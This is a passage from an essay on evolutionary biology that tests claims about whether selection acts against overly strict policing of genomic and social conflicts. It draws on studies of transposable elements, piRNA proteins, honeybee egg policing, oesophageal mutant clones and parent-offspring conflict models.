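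Hollister and Gaut couldn't rule out that mobile elements tend to land near genes that are already quiet. Lee and Karpen (2017), in *Pervasive epigenetic effects of Drosophila euchromatic transposable elements impact their evolution*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing two strains of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They chose 419 elements that only one of the strains had, to compare the same stretch of DNA with and without the element. In 54% of cases, a silencing mark had spread at least 1,000 letters beyond the element, and in those cases it spread 4,500 letters on average. In the species' reference strain, about a fifth of the genes in the normally active parts of the genome are within 5,000 letters of an element.

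Elements whose marks spread were also more likely to be missing from a population in Zambia, where the species probably originated, which suggests that selection keeps them rare. The effect on nearby genes was less clear. Genes with extra marks were less active more often than expected in one of the two strains, but hardly more often in the other. Some genes near an element were more active despite having more of the silencing mark.

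Other studies also suggest that the damage varies widely. In *The epigenetics effects of transposable elements are genomic context dependent*, Coronado-Zamora and González (2025) examined 2,235 elements in the same fly. They found that 816 attracted a silencing mark to the surrounding DNA and 345 attracted a mark associated with active genes. They also say there is limited evidence that spreading marks silence nearby genes. In maize, most families of one major type of mobile element have little effect on the DNA beside them, according to *Spreading of heterochromatin is limited to specific families of maize retrotransposons* (2012).

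Even where the damage is clear, these results show that strict silencing does some harm, not that selection acts against strictness. Hollister and Gaut, and Lee and Karpen, detected selection on insertions. A plant without a particular insertion does better than a plant that has it and silences it. If selection acted against strictness, then among plants with the same insertions, those that silenced them less would leave more offspring. Hollister and Gaut think the benefit of silencing often outweighs the damage to neighbouring genes. Estimates of how often elements move are ten to a hundred times higher in laboratory lines sheltered from selection than in natural populations, which implies that most new insertions are harmful enough for selection to remove them.

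One sign that selection has relaxed the policing itself comes from thale cress. Some elements near genes are unmethylated in normal plants but become heavily methylated in mutants that lack three enzymes for removing methylation. Normal plants must therefore be removing the methylation that would silence these elements, even though this lets the elements make the enzyme they use to move. Hollister and Gaut suggest that plants do this where methylation would damage an important gene. If so, selection has favoured exceptions for a small number of elements and left the policing of the rest as strict as before.

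Damage to neighbouring genes may even help to control mobile elements in the long run. In the model in *Blessing or curse* (2024), the cell silences each element more strongly when the genome contains more copies, because it makes more of the small RNAs that direct silencing. The damage from each copy rises in proportion to the number of copies, so doubling the number quadruples the total damage. Selection against animals with many copies therefore becomes steeper as the elements multiply, which can stop the increase. According to the paper, nobody has yet estimated how strong selection against these side effects is.

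The fly *Drosophila simulans*, which has fewer mobile elements than *D. melanogaster*, fits that account. Lee and Karpen found that silencing marks spread from a larger share of its elements, and that its genes for promoting silencing are generally more active. They think the stronger side effects make each insertion more harmful, and that selection therefore removes more insertions. They doubt that selection favoured the side effects directly, and suggest that it may have favoured stronger silencing during an outbreak of mobile DNA, or for some unrelated reason. Strict silencing would then harm each fly that carries an insertion near a gene, but would leave later generations with fewer insertions to silence. A comparison of two species can't establish this, but it does show that stricter policing need not put a species at a disadvantage.

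### Silencing the wrong genes

Animals have a second line of defence in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. These cells make short RNAs called piRNAs, each of which matches part of a mobile element, and the piRNAs guide proteins that destroy the element's RNA or shut down its DNA. A combined analysis of two fruit fly species found signs of adaptive evolution in 22 of 26 of the proteins in this system (Wang, Barbash and Kelleher, 2020, *Adaptive evolution among cytoplasmic piRNA proteins leads to decreased genomic auto-immunity*). This is unexpected because the cells make piRNAs from the elements' own sequences and can quickly target a new element, so the proteins should need to change little.

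*What Drives Positive Selection in the Drosophila piRNA Machinery?* (Blumenstiel, Erwin and Hemmer, 2016) proposes that the proteins evolve partly to avoid silencing the animal's own genes. It calls this the genomic autoimmunity hypothesis, after the diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. Sensitivity (detecting every mobile element) trades off against specificity (ignoring everything else). While mobile elements are spreading, selection favours proteins that act on anything resembling one. When the elements are not spreading, such proteins do little except silence useful genes by mistake, and selection favours more discriminating ones. Repeated swings between these conditions would keep the proteins evolving. In the periods without spread, selection would be acting against overly strict policing, as Renshaw-Whitman's claim requires.

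*RNA-Interference Pathways Display High Rates of Adaptive Protein Evolution in Multiple Invertebrates* lists two other explanations. Mobile elements might evolve ways to block the proteins, which would then evolve to escape the block, or the proteins might have to adapt whenever a new element invades. Under both, selection favours better suppression and does not penalise strictness.

Wang and colleagues tested what the changes in three of the proteins do. They took female *D. melanogaster* that were completely sterile because they lacked a working version of one of these proteins, and gave them the gene for it from either *D. melanogaster* or *D. simulans*. If the proteins had evolved mainly to suppress mobile DNA better, the flies' own version should control their mobile DNA better than the foreign one.

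The fly's own and foreign versions of the proteins controlled most elements equally well, and in all five families that differed, the foreign version silenced the element more strongly. But for two of the three proteins, the foreign version also interfered more with the RNA of the fly's ordinary genes and was somewhat less efficient at producing piRNAs. Females with the foreign versions were less fertile. Wang and colleagues conclude that selection on these proteins has at least partly favoured specificity, and that avoiding damage to the animal's own genes may be a critical target of selection.

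This is the closest thing to direct evidence that selection has acted against indiscriminate policing, but it leaves two gaps. The experiment can't show that silencing ordinary genes caused the loss of fertility, because the foreign protein may work badly with another species' proteins in other ways. Each species' proteins may also have adapted to avoid that species' own genes, in which case the *D. simulans* version would silence ordinary genes in *D. melanogaster* but not in *D. simulans*. Testing the *D. melanogaster* versions in *D. simulans* would help to distinguish these possibilities.

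*Nested likelihood-ratio testing of the nonsynonymous:synonymous ratio* (2025) tested the prediction that these proteins adapt faster in species with more mobile DNA, and found more adaptation in *D. melanogaster* than in two relatives with more repetitive DNA. This result fits poorly with a simple arms race, but it doesn't show that autoimmunity is the cause, which the study still describes as unknown.

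Selection for specificity also differs somewhat from selection for tolerance. A protein that targets mobile elements but also acts on ordinary genes by mistake can improve in two ways. It can act less often, which lets more mobile elements through, or it can distinguish the two more reliably, which reduces the harm done by strict policing without making it laxer.

### Eggs destroyed by mistake

Honeybee workers face the same problem of telling targets apart when they remove eggs laid by other workers. They destroy about 98% of these eggs, but in early experiments they also destroyed about half of the queen's. Losses that high would make policing very harmful to the colony. However, the researchers had moved the eggs into test cells with forceps, mostly in colonies unrelated to the queen that laid them, and either the handling or the move to another colony might have made the eggs seem foreign.

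Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014), in *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, left the queen's eggs where she had laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of her eggs from the cells used for raising males (drones) and 4.1% from the cells used for raising workers. Within three days, the queen had laid new eggs in 85% of the emptied drone cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells. By these figures, the mistakes left only about 1.4% of all the drone cells and 1.6% of all the worker cells without an egg.

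The replacements matter because even a low error rate leads to many mistakes when cheating is rare. Suppose that workers laid 50 of 1,000 eggs in drone cells and the queen laid the rest. At these rates, policing would destroy 91 of the queen's eggs by mistake and only 49 of the workers'. But the queen would replace all but about 14 of her lost eggs. A whole can therefore lose less to policing by correcting mistakes as well as by avoiding them.

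A rough calculation shows how much difference the better measurement makes. It assumes that the queen has ten effective mates, so that a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to the queen's sons and 0.3 to other workers' sons, and that each worker's son would replace one of the queen's. If policing loses 1.4% of the queen's male eggs, it benefits a worker's genes when unpoliced workers would produce more than about 3.6% of the males. If police destroyed half of the queen's male eggs and she replaced 85% of them, the threshold would be about 19%. If she replaced none, policing would never benefit a worker's genes.

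In a doctoral thesis on honeybees, Châline (2004) found that the queen's eggs were safer in worker cells, where workers don't normally lay. He also found less policing in those cells, and pointed out that this could reduce the number of eggs removed by mistake. Policing seems to be adjusted to the risk, but it differed greatly between colonies, which suggests that selection hasn't settled on a single best level.

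Queenless honey bee colonies provide stronger evidence of selection against policing. If a colony loses its queen and fails to raise a replacement, the workers normally stop policing, lay eggs and raise a last batch of males before the colony dies out. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, 2004) describes a colony that kept policing. About one worker in eight had active ovaries, and the workers laid many eggs. Châline's thesis reports that one such colony raised none of its workers' eggs and died without producing any males.

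In a colony without a queen, workers' sons no longer displace the queen's, so policing protects nothing and would destroy the colony's last chance to reproduce. Workers that stop policing at this point pass on genes that would otherwise be lost. Selection against policing is the obvious explanation for why queenless colonies normally stop, though nobody has observed it happening over generations. It has not made policing milder in colonies with a laying queen, where workers still destroy nearly every egg that another worker lays.

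### When strictness is cheap

Experiments on cancer in mice show the same difference between turning policing up everywhere and turning it on when needed. The protein p53 responds to DNA damage by killing the cell or stopping it from dividing, which prevents many tumours. In 2002, Tyner and colleagues described mice with one normal copy of the p53 gene and one shortened copy, which together made p53 overactive. The mice had fewer tumours than usual, but they aged early and died sooner. A body needs to replace worn-out cells, and one plausible explanation is that the overactive protein held back too many cells that were still useful.

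In the same year, García-Cao and colleagues reported on mice with extra copies of the normal p53 gene, together with the DNA that controls when it is active. These mice responded more strongly to DNA damage and had fewer tumours, but they aged normally. The two experiments differ in more than regulation, since the shortened gene makes an abnormal protein. Still, they show that stronger protection against cancer doesn't have to come with early ageing.

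Tyner's mice therefore show that one form of strictness can shorten life. This doesn't mean selection acts against it, because mice that die sooner in a laboratory wouldn't necessarily leave fewer descendants in the wild. Most wild mice probably die of other causes before a tumour could kill them, so even if the extra copies in García-Cao's mice do no harm, their benefit may be too small for selection to act on. That could explain why mice haven't evolved them.

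Cheap policing weakens the case for tolerance more than one might expect. In the formula at the start of this section, a whole that polices completely, instead of stopping at the best level, loses

$$W(a^*) - W(1) = \frac{c^2}{4h}$$

The penalty on complete policing depends on the square of the policing cost, so reducing the cost tenfold reduces the penalty a hundredfold. The table shows how large the effective population must be for selection to outweigh chance, with the harm fixed at h = 0.2.

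| Cost of complete policing, c | Best level of policing | Penalty for policing completely | Effective population needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 1.25% | about 70 |
| 1% | 0.975 | 0.0125% | about 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.9975 | 0.000125% | about 800,000 |

In a mammal species with the median effective population size of 61,000, selection would act against complete policing in the first two rows but not in the third. If policing costs only 0.1%, the best level is so close to complete policing that selection would not favour one over the other.

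When a conflict is harmless (h = 0), policing it saves nothing, so a whole that polices completely loses all of c. If c is 0.1%, selection would act against that policing in any population with an effective size above about 1,000. The third claim is therefore much more secure for police that stop only a harmless conflict than for police that stop a harmful one too thoroughly.

Real policing mechanisms often suppress harmful and harmless elements with the same machinery. A cell that already makes the proteins for silencing dangerous mobile elements probably needs few extra resources to silence a harmless one. Selection therefore depends on the burden added by silencing that one element, which may be close to zero if the element lies far from any gene. If the element lies beside an important gene, the added burden includes damage to that gene, and selection can favour sparing the element while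 the machinery continues to silence the others.

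## Whether tolerated competition benefits the whole

Renshaw-Whitman argues that strict policing, by stopping competition among subunits, might also remove variation that the whole could have used later. If he is right, selection could act against strict policing even when it uses no resources and never hits the wrong target.

### From neutral variation to later adaptation

Most mutations have little or no effect on fitness when they occur, but they can change the effects of later mutations. A genome that gains a spare copy of a gene works much as before, but mutations can now alter the spare while the original keeps working. In plants, a gene involved in making pigments duplicated twice, and selection then seems to have improved the copies for separate functions that a single protein had combined (Castellanos, Wickramasinghe and Betrán, 2024, *The roles of gene duplications in the dynamics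 of evolutionary conflicts*).

Renshaw-Whitman applies this reasoning to a whole made of competing subunits. The subunits act as the whole's genome, so a change in a subunit is in effect a mutation of the whole. If wholes prevented every such change, selection among them would have no variation to act on. The noise floor allows slightly harmful changes to accumulate, and some may become useful when conditions change. He regards the harm they do to the individual in the meantime as a tradeoff that lets its lineage explore new variations.

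Selection can favour that sacrifice only if lineages that make it outlast those that don't. Renshaw-Whitman shows how this could happen with an imaginary tribe that can live in one of two places. In the garden, it grows tenfold in 99% of generations and dies out in the other 1%. On the heath, it always grows by 10%. Tribes in the garden do far better at first, but only 37% of them last 100 generations and about one in 23,000 lasts 1,000, so over a long enough period selection favours the heath.

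Tolerance could win in the same way if strictly policed lineages repeatedly faced crises that they lacked the variation to survive. But ordinary mutation also supplies variation, so survival would have to depend on the extra variation from tolerated competition.

### Mutant cells in the oesophagus

The clearest case of tolerated competition helping the whole comes from the lining of the oesophagus, where the benefit is immediate. Cells at the base of the lining divide throughout life to replace those lost from the surface. On average, half of the new cells keep dividing, and the other half mature and move up towards the surface. If a mutation causes more than half of a cell's descendants to keep dividing, those descendants, known as a clone, can spread sideways and displace their neighbours.

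In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (2018), Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues measured how far such clones had spread in the oesophagus of nine dead organ donors, aged 20 to 75, with no known oesophageal disease. They sequenced 74 cancer-related genes in each of 844 small samples, about 17 cm² in total. The tissue looked normal under the microscope, but mutations in 14 of the genes had helped cells to spread.

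To detect selection among clones, Martincorena and colleagues compared mutations that alter a protein with silent ones, which shouldn't affect a clone's growth. Across all 74 genes, mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected from the silent ones. Without selection, the ratio would be 1. So about 88% (1 − 1/8.6) of these mutations became common enough to detect because they helped their cells compete.

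The gene with the most mutations was *NOTCH1*, which helps control whether cells mature. It was mutated in 1–6% of cells in the three donors under 40, and in roughly 30–80% of cells in five of the six older donors. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* cites similar figures for all clones that selection favours, which cover less than 10% of the lining in people in their twenties and up to 80% in those over 60.

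Only about 10% of cancers from this lining have a *NOTCH1* mutation. Over 90% have a mutation in *TP53*, the gene for p53, though only a minority of healthy cells do. If half the cells in a healthy oesophagus have a *NOTCH1* mutation but only one cancer in ten starts from such a cell, each mutant cell is about a ninth as likely to start a cancer as a cell without the mutation. The true difference may be smaller, because many cancers probably begin years earlier, when fewer cells have the mutation.

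In *Precancer*, Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021) tested in mice whether competition from mutant clones also removes tumours. For eight weeks, the mice drank water containing diethylnitrosamine, a chemical in tobacco smoke that causes mutations. Ten days after the treatment ended, each oesophagus contained hundreds of tiny tumours, some with only about 20 cells, scattered among normal-looking mutant clones. Most of the tumours disappeared over the next few months. A year after treatment, a mouse has about one tumour on average.

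The tumour cells weren't dying, and they divided about as fast as the cells around them. Mice with severely defective immune systems lost just as many tumours. Chance alone could produce a similar decline, since a small tumour disappears if all its dividing cells happen to mature. To separate competition from chance, Colom and colleagues blocked Notch signalling in scattered cells of the lining. Those cells spread quickly, and tumours disappeared faster in proportion to the area the new clones covered. When the researchers gave other mice a drug that blocks Notch signalling throughout the lining, the mutants lost their advantage and fewer tumours disappeared.

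The peer-reviewed version, *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, concludes that competition with neighbouring clones eliminates most new tumours. This competition also leaves the strongest competitors in place, since more than 98% of the mouse tumours that survived for a year had mutations in *Notch1* or *Atp2a2*. Nobody yet knows whether competition eliminates most new tumours in humans.

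### Why the body can tolerate these clones

The clones do little harm because they behave normally once they have taken over the lining. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, deleted *Notch1* from cells in the mouse oesophagus. The mutants divided no faster than normal cells, but more of their offspring kept dividing. When a clone lacked both copies of the gene, the normal cells next to it also matured early and made room for it. Once mutants filled the whole lining, they produced dividing and maturing cells in the usual proportions, and a year later the lining had its normal thickness and density.

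A related experiment blocked Notch signalling in another way and made the dividing layer 30% more crowded. But the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours a year or more later, according to *Cell competition*.

Losing *Notch1* also slows tumour growth. Abby and colleagues gave cancer-causing chemicals to mice with two, one or no working copies of the gene in the lining. All three groups developed similar numbers of tumours, but the tumours were smaller in mice with no working copy. An antibody that blocks NOTCH1 also reduced the size of tumours in normal mice.

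The similar numbers are a little surprising given the earlier experiments. If every cell lacks *Notch1*, no clone gains an advantage over a tumour by losing it, so one might expect more tumours to survive. But the two research groups used different chemical treatments, and mutations in other genes may have kept the competition going.

Some of the other clones that spread are more dangerous. Mutations in *PIK3CA*, for example, occur repeatedly in tumours. *Organismal metabolism regulates the expansion of oncogenic PIK3CA mutant clones* reports 57 clones with such mutations in the human samples that Martincorena and colleagues collected, and on average these were among the largest clones.

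Competition may restrain some dangerous clones. In the computer model from *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding determine the expansion*, cells with blocked Notch signalling eventually excluded p53 mutants from the tissue. But *Environmental Drivers of Malignant Clonal Selection in Precancerous Lesion Evolution* describes how clones that lead to cancer can eventually overcome the benign clones that hold them back.

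Something partly similar happens in the colon. In people with ulcerative colitis, clones spread if they have mutations that weaken certain inflammatory signals, but those mutations are rare in colorectal cancers, according to *Immunomodulation by Inflammation during Liver and Gastrointestinal Tumorigenesis and Aging*. Nobody seems to have shown that these clones remove tumours.

Competition that the body tolerates can thus protect it, as in the oesophagus, but this is not evidence that selection favoured tolerance for that reason. *NOTCH1* clones were scarce in the donors under 40, so most of the protection would come after people have had most of their children, when selection is weak. The body may tolerate these clones because stopping them would bring little benefit. The clones also die with the body, so they cannot pass variation to its descendants.

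### Parasites that became useful

Mobile DNA does pass from parent to offspring, so it can supply variation over many generations. Bendich and Rogers describe several elements that now help their hosts. The purpose of retrons, which are genetic elements in bacteria, puzzled biologists for 35 years until researchers recognised them as part of a defence against viruses. In complex cells, DNA derived from mobile elements helps to form the ends of chromosomes and the regions used to pull chromosomes apart during division. The vertebrate immune system makes a huge variety of antibodies by cutting and rejoining DNA, using proteins descended from those that once moved a mobile element.

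Splicing, the process that removes introns from a gene's message, may be the most far-reaching example. Group II introns, which are found in bacteria and mitochondria, can splice themselves. The intron's RNA folds up, cuts itself out of the message and joins the two loose ends. Most introns in complex cells can't do this and depend on the spliceosome, a large machine made of RNA and protein. The spliceosome's RNA carries out the same chemical steps as a group II intron, and one of its central proteins resembles the protein that group II introns use to insert themselves elsewhere. Most biologists therefore think the spliceosome and the introns it removes both descend from group II introns.

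Complex cells later came to use splicing to make several proteins from one gene, by joining different parts of the same message. But this later benefit can't explain why cells first tolerated introns. Bendich and Rogers conclude that, for most of the 213 introns they studied, splicing would not have restored the original message exactly, so many insertions probably altered the gene's product.

Policing can also produce new and useful machinery. Castellanos and colleagues describe a very large family of mammalian proteins, most of which seem to recognise and silence mobile elements. New members spread when they suppress an active element, and the genome may lose them once that element has decayed. Bendich and Rogers think RNA editing, in which a cell alters a gene's message before using it, began as a defence against mobile DNA. A genome with many inventions that came from conflict could therefore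 have a history of strict policing.

### When the benefit comes too late

A future benefit doesn't protect a variant from selection in the present. Suppose some members of a population police less strictly and therefore leave 0.01% fewer offspring. If they start as half the population, they will be about one in 22,000 after 100,000 generations, and any benefit that arises a million generations later will come too late. If the loss is too small for selection to outweigh chance, chance determines whether the variant spreads, usually in far less than a million generations. With an effective population size of 10,000, a neutral variant that spreads to the whole population takes about 40,000 generations on average.

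Sexual reproduction makes the problem worse. Suppose a gene for laxer policing leads to a useful new variant on another chromosome, and the variant gives its carriers 5% more offspring. The gene and the variant have an even chance of separating each generation, so they stay together for only about two generations on average. The gene gets roughly 10% more copies in one family, while the variant may spread through the entire population without it. In asexual organisms, the two stay together, so the gene spreads as far as the variant does.

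In sexual species, then, a distant benefit could favour tolerance mainly through selection among populations or species. Tolerance would have to become universal in some lineages by chance, and those lineages would then have to survive longer or split into new species more often. Renshaw-Whitman recognises part of this difficulty. He expects selection to favour such long-term strategies only if the immediate loss is too small for selection to act on and the eventual gain to the lineage is large enough. He also thinks dramatic examples are uncommon in biology, and claims only that such effects can exist.

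Experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* suggest that mobile genetic elements can benefit their hosts, at least without sex. In 1985, Chao and McBroom reported that bacteria carrying the mobile element Tn10 could outcompete bacteria without it. In the carriers that became more common, part of Tn10 had inserted a copy of itself at the same new place in the genome. Bacteria that later lost this insertion became less fit, so the insertion was evidently a useful mutation. This is probably the closest experimental support for the exploration argument, but the benefit appeared within the course of a laboratory experiment, and the bacteria had not evolved to tolerate Tn10 because of this benefit.

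Selection can also favour a greater capacity to evolve when no conflict is involved. In one of Richard Lenski's long-running populations of *E. coli*, the lineage that eventually took over was less fit after 500 generations than the one it displaced. Woods and colleagues reported in 2011 that it won because it had better opportunities for further adaptation. Both lineages were large enough to survive until those opportunities mattered. A rare variant that tolerates competition may not survive that long.

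The long history of bacteria is evidence against the idea that tolerance is necessary. Bacteria police mobile DNA strictly, yet Bendich and Rogers date the first bacteria to at least 3.5 billion years ago, more than a billion years before the first complex cells. Retrons also show that strictly policed genomes can still use such elements. A defender of the exploration argument could reply that bacterial populations are so large that ordinary mutation gives them all the variation they need. If so, tolerance should matter most in small populations, where slightly harmful variation is also most likely to accumulate by chance.

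### Constructive neutral evolution

Constructive neutral evolution, which Arlin Stoltzfus named in 1999, is another explanation for complex machinery such as the spliceosome. On this account, a cell can come to depend on an additional part without ever being better off for having it.

Suppose a cell has a molecule that could help a protein fold, although the protein folds well without it. A mutation that makes the protein fold badly on its own is then harmless, because the molecule makes up for it. Once the mutation spreads by chance, the cell can no longer do without the molecule. Further mutations can then make the cell depend on it in other ways.

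This process tends to go in one direction, even without selection for complexity. Suppose ten sites in the protein can each mutate to make it depend on the helper, and the reverse mutations are just as common. If the helper is always present and none of these mutations affects fitness, each site will be in the dependent state half the time in the long run. The protein can do without the helper only when none of the ten sites is in that state, which is about 1/1,024 (1/2¹⁰) of the time. A cell can therefore come to need the helper without ever having benefited from it.

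The spliceosome could have evolved in much the same way. If one group II intron made molecules that also helped other introns splice, those other introns could have lost the ability to splice themselves without harming the cell. As more introns relied on the shared molecules, the cell would have come to need them. Group II introns could have spread through the genome by copying themselves, even if the cell gained nothing from the shared molecules.

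RNA editing may have grown in the same way. Bendich and Rogers call the process extremely inefficient in trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. By one count they cite, trypanosomes have around 900 to 1,200 genes for small RNAs that guide the editing of a few kinds of messenger RNA. Once the cell could edit its messenger RNA, mutations that editing corrected would have been harmless, and each would have made editing harder to lose. This could be true even if editing began as a defence against mobile DNA.

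Renshaw-Whitman's essay refers readers to constructive neutral evolution, which is partly compatible with the essay's own view. Both allow that a part can accumulate without benefit and become useful later, but they differ on whether selection has favoured lineages because they tolerated such parts.

### How to tell the two apart

Removing a part and seeing whether the organism suffers is a poor test, because both accounts predict that it may. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a pair of genes that make a toxin and its antidote. Castellanos and colleagues recount that researchers thought the antidote gene was essential for building a pharynx, because worms that inherit the toxin but lack the antidote die with a defective one. But worms with neither gene do as well as worms with both, so the antidote gene is essential only when the toxin is present.

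Comparing the present machinery with a simpler ancestor is more informative. Finnigan and colleagues did this in 2012 for a ring of proteins in a cellular pump. The ring contains three kinds of protein in fungi but only two in most other complex organisms, because one of the genes duplicated in fungi. Finnigan's team reconstructed the protein that existed before the duplication and put it into yeast, where it could do the work of both its descendants. Each descendant had lost the ability to fill some positions in the ring, so yeast now needs both. The extra protein made the pump more complicated without any sign of a new function, as constructive neutral evolution predicts.

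Even if a part is useful, selection may not have favoured the tolerance that let it accumulate. Showing that it did would require comparing lineages that police strictly with lineages that don't. Many biologists use a similar comparison to argue that sex has a long-term advantage. Most asexual animals and plants are recent offshoots of sexual lineages, which suggests that asexual lineages tend to die out early. If strict policing were a similar handicap, strictly policed lineages would usually be recent offshoots of laxer ones, after allowing for differences in population size and ways of life.

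Microbes would allow a more direct test. Two strains that differ only in how strongly they silence a mobile element could compete in constant conditions and in conditions that change every few hundred generations. If the exploration account is right, the laxer strain should do better mainly after a change, and its successful descendants should have useful mutations that the element caused. Giving the stricter strain another source of mutations should remove most of the difference. If the laxer strain accumulates more elements and comes to depend on some of them, but wins no more often when conditions change, constructive neutral evolution would be the better explanation. Repeating the experiment in yeast, with and without sex, would show whether the benefit lasts when recombination can separate tolerance from the variation it produces.

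## Why some seriously harmful conflicts persist

Whether lax policing is beneficial in the long run is uncertain, but the first claim, that selection suppresses the conflicts that harm the whole, can be tested more directly. Some conflicts have lasted for a very long time even though the damage they do is serious, early and obvious.

Some house mice, for example, carry the t-haplotype, a large block of chromosome 17. It is the mouse driver for which searches have found no established suppressor. Presgraves and colleagues report that a male with one copy passes it to 90–100% of his offspring, because his sperm without it swim badly. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. If every female mated at random with one male, a lethal variant that males passed to 90% of their offspring would spread until two thirds of adults carried it, and it would then kill a fifth of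 all embryos. In real populations, at most about 30% of mice carry the t-haplotype. Even at that frequency, a lethal variant would kill about 4% of embryos, which is more than 2,000 times the noise floor in a mammal with the median effective population size.

The harm done by such a driver can also grow over time. Both the t-haplotype and a similar driver in maize contain inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome. Inversions keep the driver's parts together by preventing it from exchanging DNA with the normal chromosome. But without that exchange, selection is less able to remove harmful mutations from the inverted stretches, so they accumulate.

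A seriously harmful conflict can persist if neither side gains by stopping first, or if the animals' way of life protects the selfish gene from the damage it does.

### A tug-of-war in the womb

Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, modelled a conflict that neither side gains by ending. A mammal fetus grows on resources that its mother could otherwise save for her next offspring. As in Haig's half-sibling example, the genes a fetus inherits from its mother (maternal genes) each have an even chance of being in that next offspring too, but those from its father (paternal genes) have no chance if an unrelated male fathers it.

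If the fetus takes a share y of the disputed resource, its fitness rises by 1 − (1 − y)², so each extra bit helps it less than the one before. The next offspring gets the remaining 1 − y and benefits in the same way. A gene with relatedness r to the next offspring does best when y maximises the fetus's gain plus r times the sibling's, which happens at

$$y^* = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

For maternal genes r is 1/2, so the best share is two thirds. For paternal genes in a species where the mother takes a new mate each time she breeds, r is 0 and the best share is everything.

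Each side can make more of the gene products that push growth its way. Kennedy and Higginson call the paternal effort p and the maternal effort m, and measure the outcome as

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-m}{2}$$

At x = 0 the fetus takes the maternal optimum, and at x = 1 the paternal one. Pulling also damages the fetus, which loses λk² of its fitness, where k is the average of the efforts p and m, and λ is the riskiness of escalation. Doubling both efforts quadruples the damage. The next offspring gains a fraction q of what the fetus loses, for instance because a pregnancy that fails early leaves the mother with more resources for the next one.

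Earlier work suggests several reasons why genes that pull a trait in opposite directions would do damage. Their products may also affect traits that the conflict does not involve. If two strong opposing forces act on the body and one fails by accident, the body is left badly off balance. Very active genes also tend to vary more in their output, which makes abnormal development more likely.

Selection increases each side's effort until a little more would lose as much through damage as it gained in resources. With promiscuous mothers, the two efforts then balance at

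$$x = \frac{q-2}{q-5}$$

This is 0.4 when the next offspring recovers nothing and 0.25 when it recovers everything, so the outcome is always closer to the maternal optimum.

At q = 0, maternal genes have the advantage because they gain more from pulling. Halfway between the two optima, the fetus already has five sixths of the resource, and a little more would raise its fitness at a rate of only 1/3. The same amount would raise the sibling's fitness at a rate of 5/3. Pulling is therefore worth 1/3 to the paternal genes and 1/2 to the maternal ones, which gain half the sibling's rate (5/6) and lose the fetus's (1/3).

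At q = 1, maternal genes also lose less than paternal genes when the fetus is harmed. If the fetus loses one unit of fitness, the sibling gains one, and a maternal gene has an even chance of being in that sibling. The damage therefore reduces the success of maternal genes by half a unit and that of paternal genes by a full unit. Maternal genes can therefore escalate further and gain more influence over the fetus, which moves the outcome from 0.4 to 0.25.

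### Lower risk, more escalation

The riskiness λ doesn't appear in the formula for x, so making escalation safer doesn't change who wins, but it does change how much effort both sides make. At q = 0 the average effort k is 1/(15λ), so the damage, λk², is 1/(225λ). The table gives damage in units where the entire disputed resource is worth 1 to an offspring.

| Riskiness λ | Maternal effort | Paternal effort | Damage to the fetus | Share the fetus takes |
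|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.044 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.004 | 80% |

Cutting riskiness to a third triples both escalation and damage. In the last row, the danger is so great that paternal genes do best by pushing slightly towards the maternal optimum.

At λ = 0.1, both sides would do better if neither pulled. The fetus would then be undamaged and take five sixths of the resource. Compared with that outcome, the conflict reduces the success of paternal genes by 0.057 and that of maternal genes by 0.029, even though the maternal genes win. But either side would lose even more if it alone stopped pulling, so the damage persists even though selection acts on it in every generation.

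The maximum damage depends on whether escalation has a ceiling. Kennedy and Higginson also analysed a version in which neither effort could exceed 1. When the risk is low in this version, both sides exert maximum effort, the outcome is an even split, and the damage is only λ. With this ceiling and q = 0, damage would be greatest, at about 0.06, when λ is about 0.07, and making escalation safer than that would reduce the damage.

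Riskiness also affects the outcome if one side can act earlier in development. Suppose paternal genes move first and q is 0. If λ is 0.1, maternal genes respond to more pulling by pulling harder, and x falls to 0.29. If λ is 1, the paternal genes' first move already creates most of the danger that maternal genes can tolerate, so maternal genes pull less, and x rises to 0.8. When maternal genes move first at λ = 1, x is only 0.07. This version assumes that late-acting genes respond to what the other side has already done in the same body, which no experiment has tested.

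All of this is theoretical. Kennedy and Higginson point out that nobody knows, for any real conflict within a genome, how fast damage rises with escalation or how the two sides' efforts combine to set the trait. Experiments could vary the activity of imprinted genes and record how often development fails. Species in which only some pairs are monogamous, such as prairie voles, would allow another test. If the same male fathers both offspring, both sets of genes do best with a two-thirds share and have no conflict, so genes that could respond to signs of monogamy should escalate less. Recent data link unusual imprinting at *IGF2*, a classic site of this conflict, to miscarriage, but the link could have other causes.

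The model also leaves out the unimprinted genes, which are most of the genome. Their average relatedness to the next offspring is 1/4, so their best share is 80%. The fetus already takes that share in the table, so the damage brings these genes no benefit. At λ = 0.1, a suppressor that silenced both sides would gain them 0.043. By Scott and West's reasoning, it should spread if any harm it did them was smaller than that gain. Brinkmanship can therefore explain why the two sides don't stop, but it explains lasting harm only if such a suppressor does too much harm itself or never arises.

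### When the harm costs the selfish gene little

A selfish gene that harms its carrier usually harms itself too, because it spreads through that carrier's offspring. Schenkel, Patten and Ågren (2026), in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, show how an animal's ecology can weaken or remove this constraint. They examine three kinds of selfish element. Maternal-effect killers make a mother's eggs toxic to embryos that don't inherit the element. Some bacteria that live inside insect cells alter an infected male's sperm so that embryos die when it fertilises an uninfected female's eggs. Spermatogenic drivers, such as the t-haplotype, disable sperm that lack them.

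In all three cases, it matters whether selection is hard or soft. Under hard selection, every death reduces the number of survivors, whereas under soft selection, the food a mother can supply or the space in a territory roughly fixes that number, and others replace the dead. Schenkel and colleagues conclude that more extreme selfishness can evolve when the harm occurs under soft selection.

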